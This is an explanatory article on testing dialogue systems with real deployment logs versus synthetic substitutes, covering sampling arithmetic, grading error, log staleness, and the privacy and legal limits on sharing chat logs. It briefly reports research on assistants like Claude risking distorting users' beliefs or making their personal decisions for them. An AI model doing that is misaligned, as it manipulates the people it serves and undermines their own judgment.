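# Real deployment dialogues and their synthetic substitutes in robustness evaluation

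## The argument for replacing real dialogues with altered ones

Robustness evaluation measures how often a conversational system fails when people write and speak to it as they ordinarily do, with slips, changes of mind and background noise. For example, a train-booking assistant might find the right destination almost every time on a test set of tidy requests, such as "I want to go to Cambridge", but look up trains to Liverpool when a caller says "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry, I mean Cambridge".

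The caller's sentence comes from *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020), which tested five language-understanding models, programs that turn a user's sentence into a structured record of what the user wants. One of them, Google's text model BERT, scored 93.4 on the original test conversations, where 100 means the model extracted every item and added nothing false. Its score fell to 86.0 after the researchers inserted hesitations and self-corrections. Self-corrections caused most of the drop, since without them the score on the altered set was about 91. In one printed example, the speaker names King's College and then corrects it to Cambridge. Of the four models shown, two recorded King's College as the destination, one recorded "king", and one recorded no destination.

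The operator cannot learn from any of this how many callers end up with the wrong ticket. The direct way to find out is to look at what callers actually said, but recordings of real calls are expensive to gather, go out of date and contain private information. Most researchers therefore test on substitutes, and Liu and colleagues briefly explain why.

### Why test sets are cleaner than use

The train-booking assistant is a task-oriented dialogue system, which helps a user finish a defined job over a few turns. *RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design as a chain of four modules. The first extracts the user's intent from the sentence, the second keeps a running record of the user's goal, the third picks the system's next action, and the fourth puts that action into words. Such a system is much easier to test than a general assistant such as ChatGPT because a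 booking has a right answer (Cambridge). A general assistant takes almost any request, and often no single reply is the correct one.

Developers of booking systems get much of their public test material from paid workers who play the customer. The best-known collection is MultiWOZ, which contains written conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains and is one of the two that Liu and colleagues altered. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) describes how the workers' scripts affected their language. In the worst cases, workers copied the script. Others rephrased it but were still influenced by it. One worker, whose script said that the restaurant should serve Chinese food and be in the south, asked for a place "in the south that serves chinese", where most people would just say "Chinese restaurant". The scripts also limited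 what could happen in a conversation. If the worker's first choice of hotel was full, the script supplied an alternative that worked, so a search never took more than two attempts.

A worker hired to play a traveller has no journey to make and little reason to hesitate or change plans. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) warned that hired people may not share the intentions and motivations of real users. Peng and colleagues write that existing benchmarks assume a "perfect" user who is always precise, concise and unambiguous.

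Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023), in *NatCS*, compared transcripts from five commercial call centres with public dialogue datasets. Real calls averaged between 53 and 100 turns, depending on the company, against 14 to 22 in four public datasets. The real calls were also harder for a small language model to predict word by word than any of the public sets. Six dialogue researchers rated short extracts for realism on a five-point scale and gave the real calls 4.71, against 2.85 and 3.36 for two of the public sets. A classifier trained on one of the public sets to label customers' and agents' turns scored 31.6 on real calls, while one trained on real calls from outside the tested domain scored 59.6. Part of the gap is to be expected, because the call-centre customers were talking to people, the public datasets imitate conversations with machines, and people speak differently to the two.

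Evaluations of general assistants have a similar problem. According to *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), medical evaluations have assumed users who give all the relevant information in one clean prompt and then follow the model's instructions perfectly. These evaluations miss variation in what patients leave out more than variation in wording.

### What a substitute can get right

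Some definitions make the question sharper. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs and contexts that an assistant meets in use, each as frequent as it really is. The *deployment failure rate* is the share of turns or conversations drawn from that mix in which the assistant fails in a stated way, such as recording the wrong city. It is an average. If D(x) is the frequency of input x in use, and f(x) the probability that the assistant fails on x, the rate is

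R = Σ D(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x.

An assistant's failure rate in deployment depends as much on how common each kind of input is as on how hard it is. Suppose that callers correct themselves in 2% of turns, and that the assistant fails on 60% of those turns and on 5% of all others. Its failure rate in deployment is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.1%. On a test set in which half the turns contain a correction, the same assistant would fail on 32.5% of turns. That figure is correct for the test set, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant fails in deployment.

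A *proxy* is any test data or procedure that evaluators use in place of deployment dialogues to estimate failures. It can be right in four ways, and may be good in one but poor in the others. It gets the *level* right if its failure rate is close to the deployment failure rate. It gets the *direction* right if its failure rate rises and falls with the deployment rate, for example after a software update. It gets the *ranking* right if it puts the better of two systems first. It gets the *coverage* right if it shows the same kinds of failure that occur in deployment, regardless of how often they occur.

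An invented example shows how a proxy can rank two assistants correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. Assistant A fails in 4% of real conversations and assistant B in 7%. On a proxy full of typing errors and self-corrections, A fails in 22% and B in 31%. A company using the proxy to choose between them would correctly pick A. But a company that had promised its customers a failure rate below 5% would wrongly reject A, because the proxy's failure rates are far too high. Dividing them by a constant would not correct them, since the proxy inflates A's rate 5.5 times and B's about 4.4 times. The proxy can also get the direction of a change wrong. If an update makes A better with typing errors but causes it to interrupt slow speakers, the proxy, which is all text, misses the interruptions and shows an improvement while callers get worse service.

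*RealSWE* (2026) compares seven coding models on a benchmark's original task descriptions and on the sparser requests that users tend to write. All seven solved fewer tasks from the sparse requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average, and MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second. If the sparse requests are closer to actual use, the original benchmark overestimated every model's performance and got the ranking only partly right.

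Evaluators go wrong when they rely on one of these properties after checking only another, or none. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for the general mistake of treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex in the world without evidence.

### The four premises

Liu and colleagues grant at the outset that dialogues from deployed systems could give a realistic distribution. They object that collecting them is "quite costly and not scalable", because it takes a large number of conversations with real users. So they built LAUG, a toolkit that automatically alters the user's side of existing dialogues (by changing words, paraphrasing, imitating speech-recognition errors and adding disfluencies), and they conclude that the result represents real noisy data well enough to test on. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

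1. Deployment dialogues give the realistic distribution.
2. They cost too much to collect.
3. A program can produce their variation in existing dialogues, with the correct answers still known.
4. Failures on the altered dialogues reflect failures in real use.

Deployment dialogues are realistic only if they are a representative sample of recent conversations with the assistant under test, or one very like it. People adjust their language to whoever is listening, as de Vries and colleagues point out, so logs from last year's clumsy assistant show only how people talked to that assistant. An unreleased system has no deployment dialogues, so every test of it is a proxy and the argument from cost is irrelevant.

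Whether real dialogues cost too much depends on what they are for. An Amazon Alexa team wrote in *Dialog Simulation with Realistic Variations for Training Goal-Oriented Conversational Systems* (2020) that collecting annotated dialogues was expensive and scaled poorly because it needed people, even though the team had a deployed assistant to draw on. But they wanted training data, and training takes far more dialogues than estimating a failure rate does. De Vries and colleagues accept that realistic training data is expensive and recommend starting with a smaller realistic set for testing alone. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they checked their toolkit against 240 utterances from real speakers. The argument from cost therefore works only if even a small graded sample is too expensive, which is a much stronger claim than that a large one is.

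**Automatic variation with known labels.** This premise has two requirements. The first is *label preservation*, which means that the correct answer stays the same after the alteration or changes in a known way. The Liverpool sentence meets this requirement because the program inserted the wrong city, so the correct answer is still Cambridge. The second is that the program's alterations include what people really do, which label preservation does not ensure. For example, a program that can insert "sorry, I mean" won't necessarily produce a caller who answers a different question from the one the assistant asked.

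**Correspondence with real failures.** The argument relies mostly on this premise, and how much evidence the premise needs depends on which of the four properties the evaluator wants. Coverage needs the least. If a person might plausibly say the altered sentence, then failing on it is a defect, however rare the sentence is, and a developer can fix it without knowing D(x). A claim about level also requires knowing how often such sentences occur. The average that Liu and colleagues report gives equal weight to each of their four kinds of alteration, but there is no reason to expect the four kinds to be equally common among callers.

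Substitute dialogues seem safer for ranking systems than for estimating how well each one performs, but two recent tests of hesitant and self-correcting speech give reason for caution. Both included a pipeline in which Whisper, a speech recogniser, passes a transcript to the language model GPT-4o. In *VocalBench-DF* (2025), this pipeline kept its accuracy when speakers revised what they were saying, while models that take in speech directly got worse. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve people acted out requests that the system had to carry out by calling software tools during the conversation. The pipeline completed 17.6% of the requests that contained a self-correction, the lowest share of the six systems compared. The tasks and the rival models differed, so the findings do not contradict each other. But a developer choosing between a pipeline and a speech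 model would draw opposite conclusions from the two tests, and only evidence from the developer's own users could show which to follow.

### What has changed since 2020

The models that Liu and colleagues tested were small by present standards (GPT-2 was the largest family) and were trained for the task on at most about 8,400 clean dialogues. Much of their trouble with self-corrections seems to have come from unfamiliarity. When the researchers added altered dialogues to the training data, BERT's score on disfluent sentences rose from 86.0 to 92.7, close to its score on the original sentences.

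Current assistants still fail when callers change their minds, though perhaps not because of it. Lin and colleagues used a case similar to the Liverpool one, in which a traveller asks for New York and then switches to Boston. The best system, GPT-Realtime, completed 58.8% of the requests with a self-correction and 60.0% of all requests. With about twenty self-correction scenarios, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

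Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, report a similar result with a simulated caller. Voice agents had to take down names, addresses and codes exactly. A text agent completed all 200 tasks, while the voice agents, which had to succeed on the same task under three different sound conditions, completed 14% to 41%. Giving the caller awkward habits, such as stating a wrong value and immediately correcting it, changed success by −3.6 points (95% confidence interval −10.4 to 3.0). A ten-point loss is still possible, and the caller did not always have occasion to show the habits. Even so, the habits explain little of such a high failure rate. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, likewise found that moving from text to clean audio lowered success far more than adding noise and varied accents. A text model completed 85% of customer-service tasks, while voice agents completed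 31–51% in clean conditions and 26–38% in realistic ones. An evaluator who only inserted 2020-style disfluencies into text would miss most of this drop.

The substitutes have changed along with the systems. Liu and colleagues altered single sentences, while Ray and Barres had a language model with a synthetic voice play the caller through 4,800 complete calls. Lin and colleagues, who insisted on human speech, had 100 recordings. This difference in scale makes the case for substitution more tempting than it was in 2020.

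Grading takes more work for general assistants than it did for booking systems. An altered booking request has the same correct answer as the original, so checking the system's output takes almost no work. An open question to a general assistant has no such answer, so a person or another model has to judge the reply, whether the question came from a log or from a program. For these assistants, replacing the real user saves the work of finding the question but not the work of judging the answer.

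## What it takes to collect, grade and renew real dialogues

Liu and colleagues call real dialogues too costly because a developer would need a large number of them. The number depends on how often the assistant fails. A few hundred conversations are enough to measure a failure that happens in one conversation in ten, but a failure that happens in one in 100,000 may not appear in the first 100,000. Someone also has to judge which conversations went wrong, and the collecting and judging start again when the assistant or its users change.

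### How many conversations

Suppose that an assistant fails in a share p of conversations, and that an evaluator picks n of them at random. The chance that none of the n contains a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure has to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Finding a failure with a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 conversations, and finding one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same arithmetic to a fixed sample of 100,000 conversations, which gives them a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if its rate is about 0.003% or more.

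A single failure is a poor guide to the rate. To measure the rate to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / h².

For a failure rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this gives about 9,500 conversations, of which about 95 would be failures. Measuring any rare failure to within a fifth of its rate takes roughly 95 failures, so a failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 9.6 million conversations. A more common failure, with a rate of 10%, takes only about 380 conversations to measure to within three percentage points.

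Liu and colleagues studied common failures. On their train and hotel booking data, simulated speech-recognition errors lowered BERT's score by 11 points. A few hundred sentences from real callers would be enough to detect a drop of that size.

A rare failure also has to appear often enough for someone to notice it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real traffic from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they could count on finding a misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, nearly seven times the rate that the 3/p rule gives for a sample of that size. They concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs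 in one of every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

The formulas assume that the conversations are independent. If a few heavy users produce much of the log, 10,000 conversations can be much less informative than 10,000 from different people. Sampling one conversation per user avoids this problem but changes what is measured, because someone who visits once a month then counts as much as someone who visits every day.

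An evaluator who already has a large log can grade far fewer conversations by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Software gives every post a risk score, and the daily sample includes risky posts more often than others. To correct for this, the estimate weights each sampled post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A rule-breaking post with a low score therefore carries a very large weight, and a few such posts can swing the day's figure. The method also doesn't reduce the amount of data to collect, since Pinterest needs the full record of views to sample from.

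### Who decides what counts as a failure

Suppose that 100,000 conversations contain 10 true failures, and a model grader catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the good conversations. That makes about 100 false alarms, so the evaluator gets about 110 flagged conversations and a failure rate of 0.11%, which is 11 times the true rate. If the assistant failed in 5% of conversations, the same grader would add about 95 false alarms to 5,000 real failures, which is too few to matter.

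*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the general formula for the share of answers that a model marks as correct, and the same algebra works for failures. If R is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches and f the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

M = R · s + (1 − R) · f.

A grader that misses a tenth of failures lowers the measured failure rate by a tenth, whether failures are common or rare. False alarms add nearly the same amount to the measured rate however low the true rate is, so they cause most of the error when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues explain that Pinterest therefore tunes its model grader mainly to avoid false alarms.

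An evaluator who knows s and f can solve for the true rate, R = (M − f) / (s − f). In the example, this gives the correct 0.01% only if the evaluator's value for f is exactly 0.1%. A value of 0.09% doubles the answer, and 0.11% reduces it to zero. Measuring f precisely enough to rule out both errors would take about 380,000 good conversations with reliable human grades, nearly four times the original sample. Having people read the 110 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms would take much less work, but it would not find any failures that the grader had missed, because those would be among the almost 100,000 unflagged conversations.

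The rate in this example is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that at such rates even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated the model's replies in such conversations agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, so two panels of clinicians could report different failure rates for the same log.

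Even a bus enquiry can be hard to grade. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues compared telephone systems that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. If a caller asks whether there is a bus to the airport, "No" may be strictly correct but unhelpful when a direct bus leaves from two blocks away. They counted a stop within 15 minutes' walk, or a bus within an hour of the requested time, as a success. A stricter rule would have raised every system's failure rate on the same calls.

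Language models have made it affordable to grade large numbers of dialogues. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times faster, with decisions of comparable quality. They were grading posts, though, and long conversations take more reading. Human graders could realistically handle 9,500 conversations, but not 300,000. If a person needs five minutes for each, the smaller set takes about 790 hours and the larger takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

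Automatic grading is of little use if its findings don't affect the final result. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes this problem at a small company whose assistant takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the company's automatic quality check flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The language model behind the check had detected many problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations, but its scoring form had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores anyway, only crashes and a few fixed rules. A test of the model alone would have missed this gap, so an evaluator has to measure the errors of the whole grading process. A script had generated the conversations, so the figures don't show how often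 real customers met these defects.

Simulated conversations with a general assistant need grading too, and false alarms are just as troublesome there if failures are rare.

### Keeping the sample current

A log includes users' reactions to the old assistant's mistakes. If the assistant misheard "Cambridge" as "Liverpool", the caller's next sentence is probably a complaint or a correction, which a better assistant would never have received. The log also records only the old assistant's failures, so to evaluate a new one, a developer must either release it or have it generate new answers to the old conversations.

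User requests also change over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons among the causes. In their week-to-week comparison, the typical variation in misbehaviour rates during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during these periods, but they suspect that the latest traffic would have given better predictions than the longer window they used.

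Logs seem to lose value gradually. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect copy of the production system, their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 based on conversations from the previous model's deployment would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. That is too inaccurate for a company that has promised a particular failure rate, but accurate enough to tell a rare failure from a common one. These models were all chat assistants from the same series, and a new ability could make old conversations obsolete much faster.

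It can be hard to tell from a log why a rate has changed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude risked distorting users' beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people were sending feedback, or users had come to trust Claude more.

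Correct answers go out of date as well. Pittsburgh's transport authority changed its bus timetable about every three months, often with only a few days' notice, and had cancelled some routes just before the challenge began, so the evaluators had to fit their live test into one timetable period. An old recorded request for the 28X would still be realistic, but someone would have to look up the right answer again.

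### Whom a log leaves out

A larger sample makes the estimate more precise only for the people and products in the log. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats and conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, and users of the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file. They say their rates are most representative of the traffic that remained.

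Suppose that 30% of an assistant's conversations are missing from its log, and that the assistant fails in 3% of those and in 1% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3%, or 1.6%, but the estimate from the log is 1%. Adding a million more conversations from the same log would only narrow the margin of error around 1%. An evaluator can reduce this error by drawing a small sample from the missing conversations, if the users and the law permit it.

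Complaints and ratings identify conversations that matter to users, but a developer who studied only these would miss failures that users liked or did not notice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers had flagged as potentially harmful to users' judgement. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to rule-breaking posts correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

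### Other ways to reach real users

A developer without a suitable log can still get people to talk to the assistant, but each way of doing so attracts different people.

| Route | Main cost | Whom it represents |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own traffic | Grading and privacy protection | Current users whose data the developer may use |
| Free access in exchange for consent | Running the model for everyone who comes | People willing to make their chats available to researchers |
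| Public comparison site | Running two or more models for each question | Visitors who want to compare models |
| Paid participants | Wages, recruitment and writing the tasks | Recruits working on somebody else's problem |
| Field trial | Engineering, and the risk of poor service | Customers who use the service during the trial |

A company with a popular assistant can collect real dialogues at little cost because its users produce them anyway. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service, about 160 times the number needed to measure a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points. For most purposes, a company of this size therefore needs a reason other than collection cost for testing only on altered dialogues.

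Very rare failures are an exception even there. For mental-health emergencies, OpenAI supplements real traffic with test conversations that it selects because they are likely to go wrong. On one such set, an update to GPT-5 cut the share of unsatisfactory replies from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. OpenAI estimates that the same update reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations in real traffic by 65%. The test correctly showed an improvement but suggested a larger one than users saw, although the real-traffic figure is uncertain.

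Outsiders need another way to collect real dialogues. To build WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, researchers gave people free use of ChatGPT's models in return for permission to publish what they wrote. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) says this arrangement may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. A few heavy users also skewed the collection. Story writing was the most common task in a random sample, but requests for explanations were the most common in a sample with one conversation per IP address. ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share, had a much higher proportion of explanations, factual questions and programming than WildChat.

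Comparison sites, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, introduce another selection bias. Visitors who come to judge the models may ask riddles they already know the answers to, which a customer who urgently needs an answer has no reason to do.

Paid participants are the easiest people to obtain. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) tested how well they stand in for customers, using Let's Go, the automated line that answered Pittsburgh's bus enquiries at night and at weekends. Thirty-nine recruits called from a landline in a laboratory and asked for journeys that the researchers had set. The study compared the resulting 102 dialogues with 200 calls made by the public over four days.

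The recruits succeeded in 80.7% of their dialogues, compared with 67% for the public. Success meant only that the system had gathered enough details to search the timetable and report a result, so neither figure shows how many callers got the right bus. Members of the public interrupted more, asked for help more often and used fewer words per turn. They typically opened with a bus number because they already knew their route, while recruits tended to name a place. The researchers transcribed the opening utterances by hand and found only background noise in 20% of the public's and 2% of the recruits'. The overall mix of actions, such as giving or confirming information, was similar in the two groups. Recruits might therefore be adequate for testing the order of a system's questions but misleading for testing how it handles noise and interruptions.

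Black and colleagues used the same bus line to test whether a trial with recruits would at least pick the best system. Speech researchers from around the world made 75 to 91 calls to each of the three systems that went on to a live test, in which the public called them over the summer of 2010. Black's team checked the outcomes by hand.

| System | Success with researchers | Success with the public |
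|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

System 3 did best in the trial with researchers, but System 4 did best with the public. Both differences are about two and a half times their standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Much of it came from speech recognition. The two systems had similar error rates with the researchers, but with the public System 3 got 42.5% of words wrong and System 4 only 35.7%. Black and colleagues suggest that System 4 gained from asking for one detail at a time, which may have kept callers' answers short and predictable. Speech recognisers have improved greatly since then, so the size of these drops is no guide to current systems. But someone calling from a noisy street still behaves differently from a researcher who has agreed to help with a test.

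The field trial required considerable engineering. The organisers had to forward calls from the transport authority to computers at each team's site, one of them in Europe, and keep the service good enough for people who needed a bus. They first had the researchers test every system and excluded one that often failed to connect. The live test was modest, with 14 days of calls for each system and 1,871 calls in all. Universities could run it because the transport authority already had the callers and was willing to forward their calls.

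## Why conversation logs are hard to share

A company that records its users' conversations can test on them in-house, but outsiders can check the result or try another assistant on the same conversations only if the company shares the text. Before sharing a customer database, a company can delete the columns of names and addresses. In a chat log, identifying details are scattered through the messages. A user who never gives her name might still be identifiable if she mentions her employer in one message, her daughter's school in another and her illness in a third.

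Facts that many people share can identify someone when combined. Suppose an assistant has a million users, and one user's history contains four unrelated facts, each true of one user in 30. About 1,000,000 / 30⁴, or 1.2 users, would fit all four. Facts about real people are correlated (nurses tend to live near hospitals), so it usually takes more than four to single someone out, but a history of several hundred messages can easily contain more.

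### What a model can infer from a cleaned history

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested whether removing users' statements about themselves makes a chat history anonymous. The researchers paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 1,242,109 user messages, and to report their age, gender and country. An openly available language model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnic background. The researchers discarded those messages, dropped people with very short histories, and had the same model guess the country, gender and age bracket of the remaining 1,057 users. The model made each guess twenty times, starting with the first 5% of the user's messages and adding another 5% each time.

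| Attribute | Correct by always giving the commonest answer | Correct from the first 5% of messages | Correct from the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 59% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Age bracket (four) | 40% | 43% | 52% |

The study's main measure is weighted F1, which counts both missed cases and false ones. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Its predictions of country improved most as it read further, so clues to country seem to accumulate over a history. Its predictions of gender hardly improved after the first few messages, and the final 76% is only ten points better than guessing that everyone is a man.

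The cleaning was lighter than the word "anonymized" suggests. The filter's instructions did not mention home towns or employers. According to the introduction, the researchers also removed named people, places and organisations, but the methods section describes a name detector that they used only for a separate count. If city names stayed in, some of the country score comes from words that an ordinary redaction tool would have deleted. But no such tool would have hidden which users were Brazilian, because they were the only one of the four groups writing in Portuguese.

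Many of the model's errors followed stereotypes. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, often misclassifying women as men because they asked about programming or finance. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases. Users who fit the stereotypes therefore lose more privacy, and other users risk being treated on the basis of wrong guesses about who they are.

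To identify a participant by name, an attacker would still have to match the inferred details with another record, such as a social-media profile. But the study shows that many details can be inferred even after explicit statements are deleted. For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also obtained search and viewing histories. The model inferred education better from the chats and religion better from YouTube searches, so someone with both records would learn more than from either alone.

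An evaluator can avoid much of this accumulation of identifying details by sharing only one conversation per user, with nothing linking it to the user's other conversations. That is enough for most robustness tests. Sharing one conversation doesn't help when that conversation contains enough to identify the user, as a pasted job application would.

### How often users reveal something personal

Counts of personal disclosures depend heavily on the detector. Llama flagged 34.5% of the donated messages as containing personal information, but it was instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise, so a question asked out of curiosity or for a friend could count as a disclosure. The timing of the flags is more informative. On average, the first half of a user's history contained 52% of them, so people kept revealing things at about the same rate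 for as long as they used ChatGPT, and deleting the opening messages of each history would not remove much of the personal information.

An earlier study by Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same difficulty in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its curators had already removed personal identifiers with an automatic tool, but a second, commercial detector still found identifiers in over 70% of the queries in a sample. This figure does not measure how many queries expose a real person. Most of the detections were names of people or organisations, and many of the people were characters in stories, who might or might not have been real. The detector also labelled some computer code as web addresses and sometimes as organisations. None of the strings it marked as international bank account numbers were actually account numbers, but most were access keys for online services,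 which are also private.

The rarer detections were more reliable. The researchers checked the email, physical and IP addresses by hand and found that almost all were labeled correctly and many belonged to real people. They discarded the passport category because of its errors, although it contained a real passport number. The 70% figure therefore overstates how many queries identify someone, but it also leaves out some that do.

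Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic that these detectors do not cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. The question contains no name or number to delete, but the user would be embarrassed if someone worked out who had asked it.

### Consent and reuse

Permission to use a conversation for one purpose rarely covers all others. In August 2025, Anthropic let users of its consumer service choose whether it could use their chats to improve its models. It said it would keep the chats of users who agreed for up to five years, and those of other users for 30 days. Agreeing to these terms does not give permission to publish the chats in a test set.

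WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, but Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether those users thought they were talking to a chatbot, a company or a group of researchers. Users also paste in emails and private messages from people who never agreed to publication.

European law sets a demanding standard for anonymity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, but under Recital 26, people are identifiable if someone could identify them by any means reasonably likely to be used. Under 2014 guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, data may fail the test if others can single a person out, link that person's records or infer facts about them. The "Safe Harbor" method in HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, is mainly a checklist of 18 types of identifier to remove. A chat log could pass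 the checklist and still fail the European test.

A company that cannot anonymize its logs has to justify each reuse under the GDPR. The regulation lets the company use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected the data for, with some allowance for scientific research that has safeguards. Checking whether an assistant works is close to the original purpose of running it, so in-house testing is probably easier to justify than publication.

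Users care more about consent and anonymisation than about who receives the data. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Each respondent judged 30 invented cases of data sharing. Respondents found sharing more acceptable with informed consent, or when the conversations were anonymised or had identifying details removed. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, although the recipients ranged from insurers to university researchers and the purposes from advertising to studying the risks of AI. Researchers therefore can't assume that users will find sharing more acceptable when it serves a good cause. The respondents also trusted anonymisation, which Zaman and Garimella's results suggest is hard to achieve.

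Even having people grade conversations can cause a dispute, because the graders have to read them. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled them about privacy. They allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

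A court can force a company to keep or hand over logs it never meant to share. The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The requirement ended for most new chats in September 2025.

The parties also fought over which logs OpenAI had to produce. The news organisations asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, reasoning that the other conversations could also show whether ChatGPT competes with those works. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January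 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). An evaluator would similarly want the whole sample, because a search for known failures can't show how common failures are.

Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy. He found that the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting how the parties could handle the evidence protected it adequately. His ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that the same logs would be safe to publish, because no such restriction would apply to published logs.

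In March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, news organisations asked a judge to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI denied violating a preservation order and opposed the request in August (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

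Logs can also become public through lawsuits. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI over the attacker's use of ChatGPT, and a US judge has refused to keep the attacker's logs secret. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the judge held that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. The judge allowed some redactions, including of weapon-making instructions and certain names.

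A company that stores conversations for future tests also stores potential legal evidence. Unless a court forbids it, the company could delete the conversations after grading them, but then it couldn't test later versions of its assistant on the same conversations.

### What redaction removes from a test

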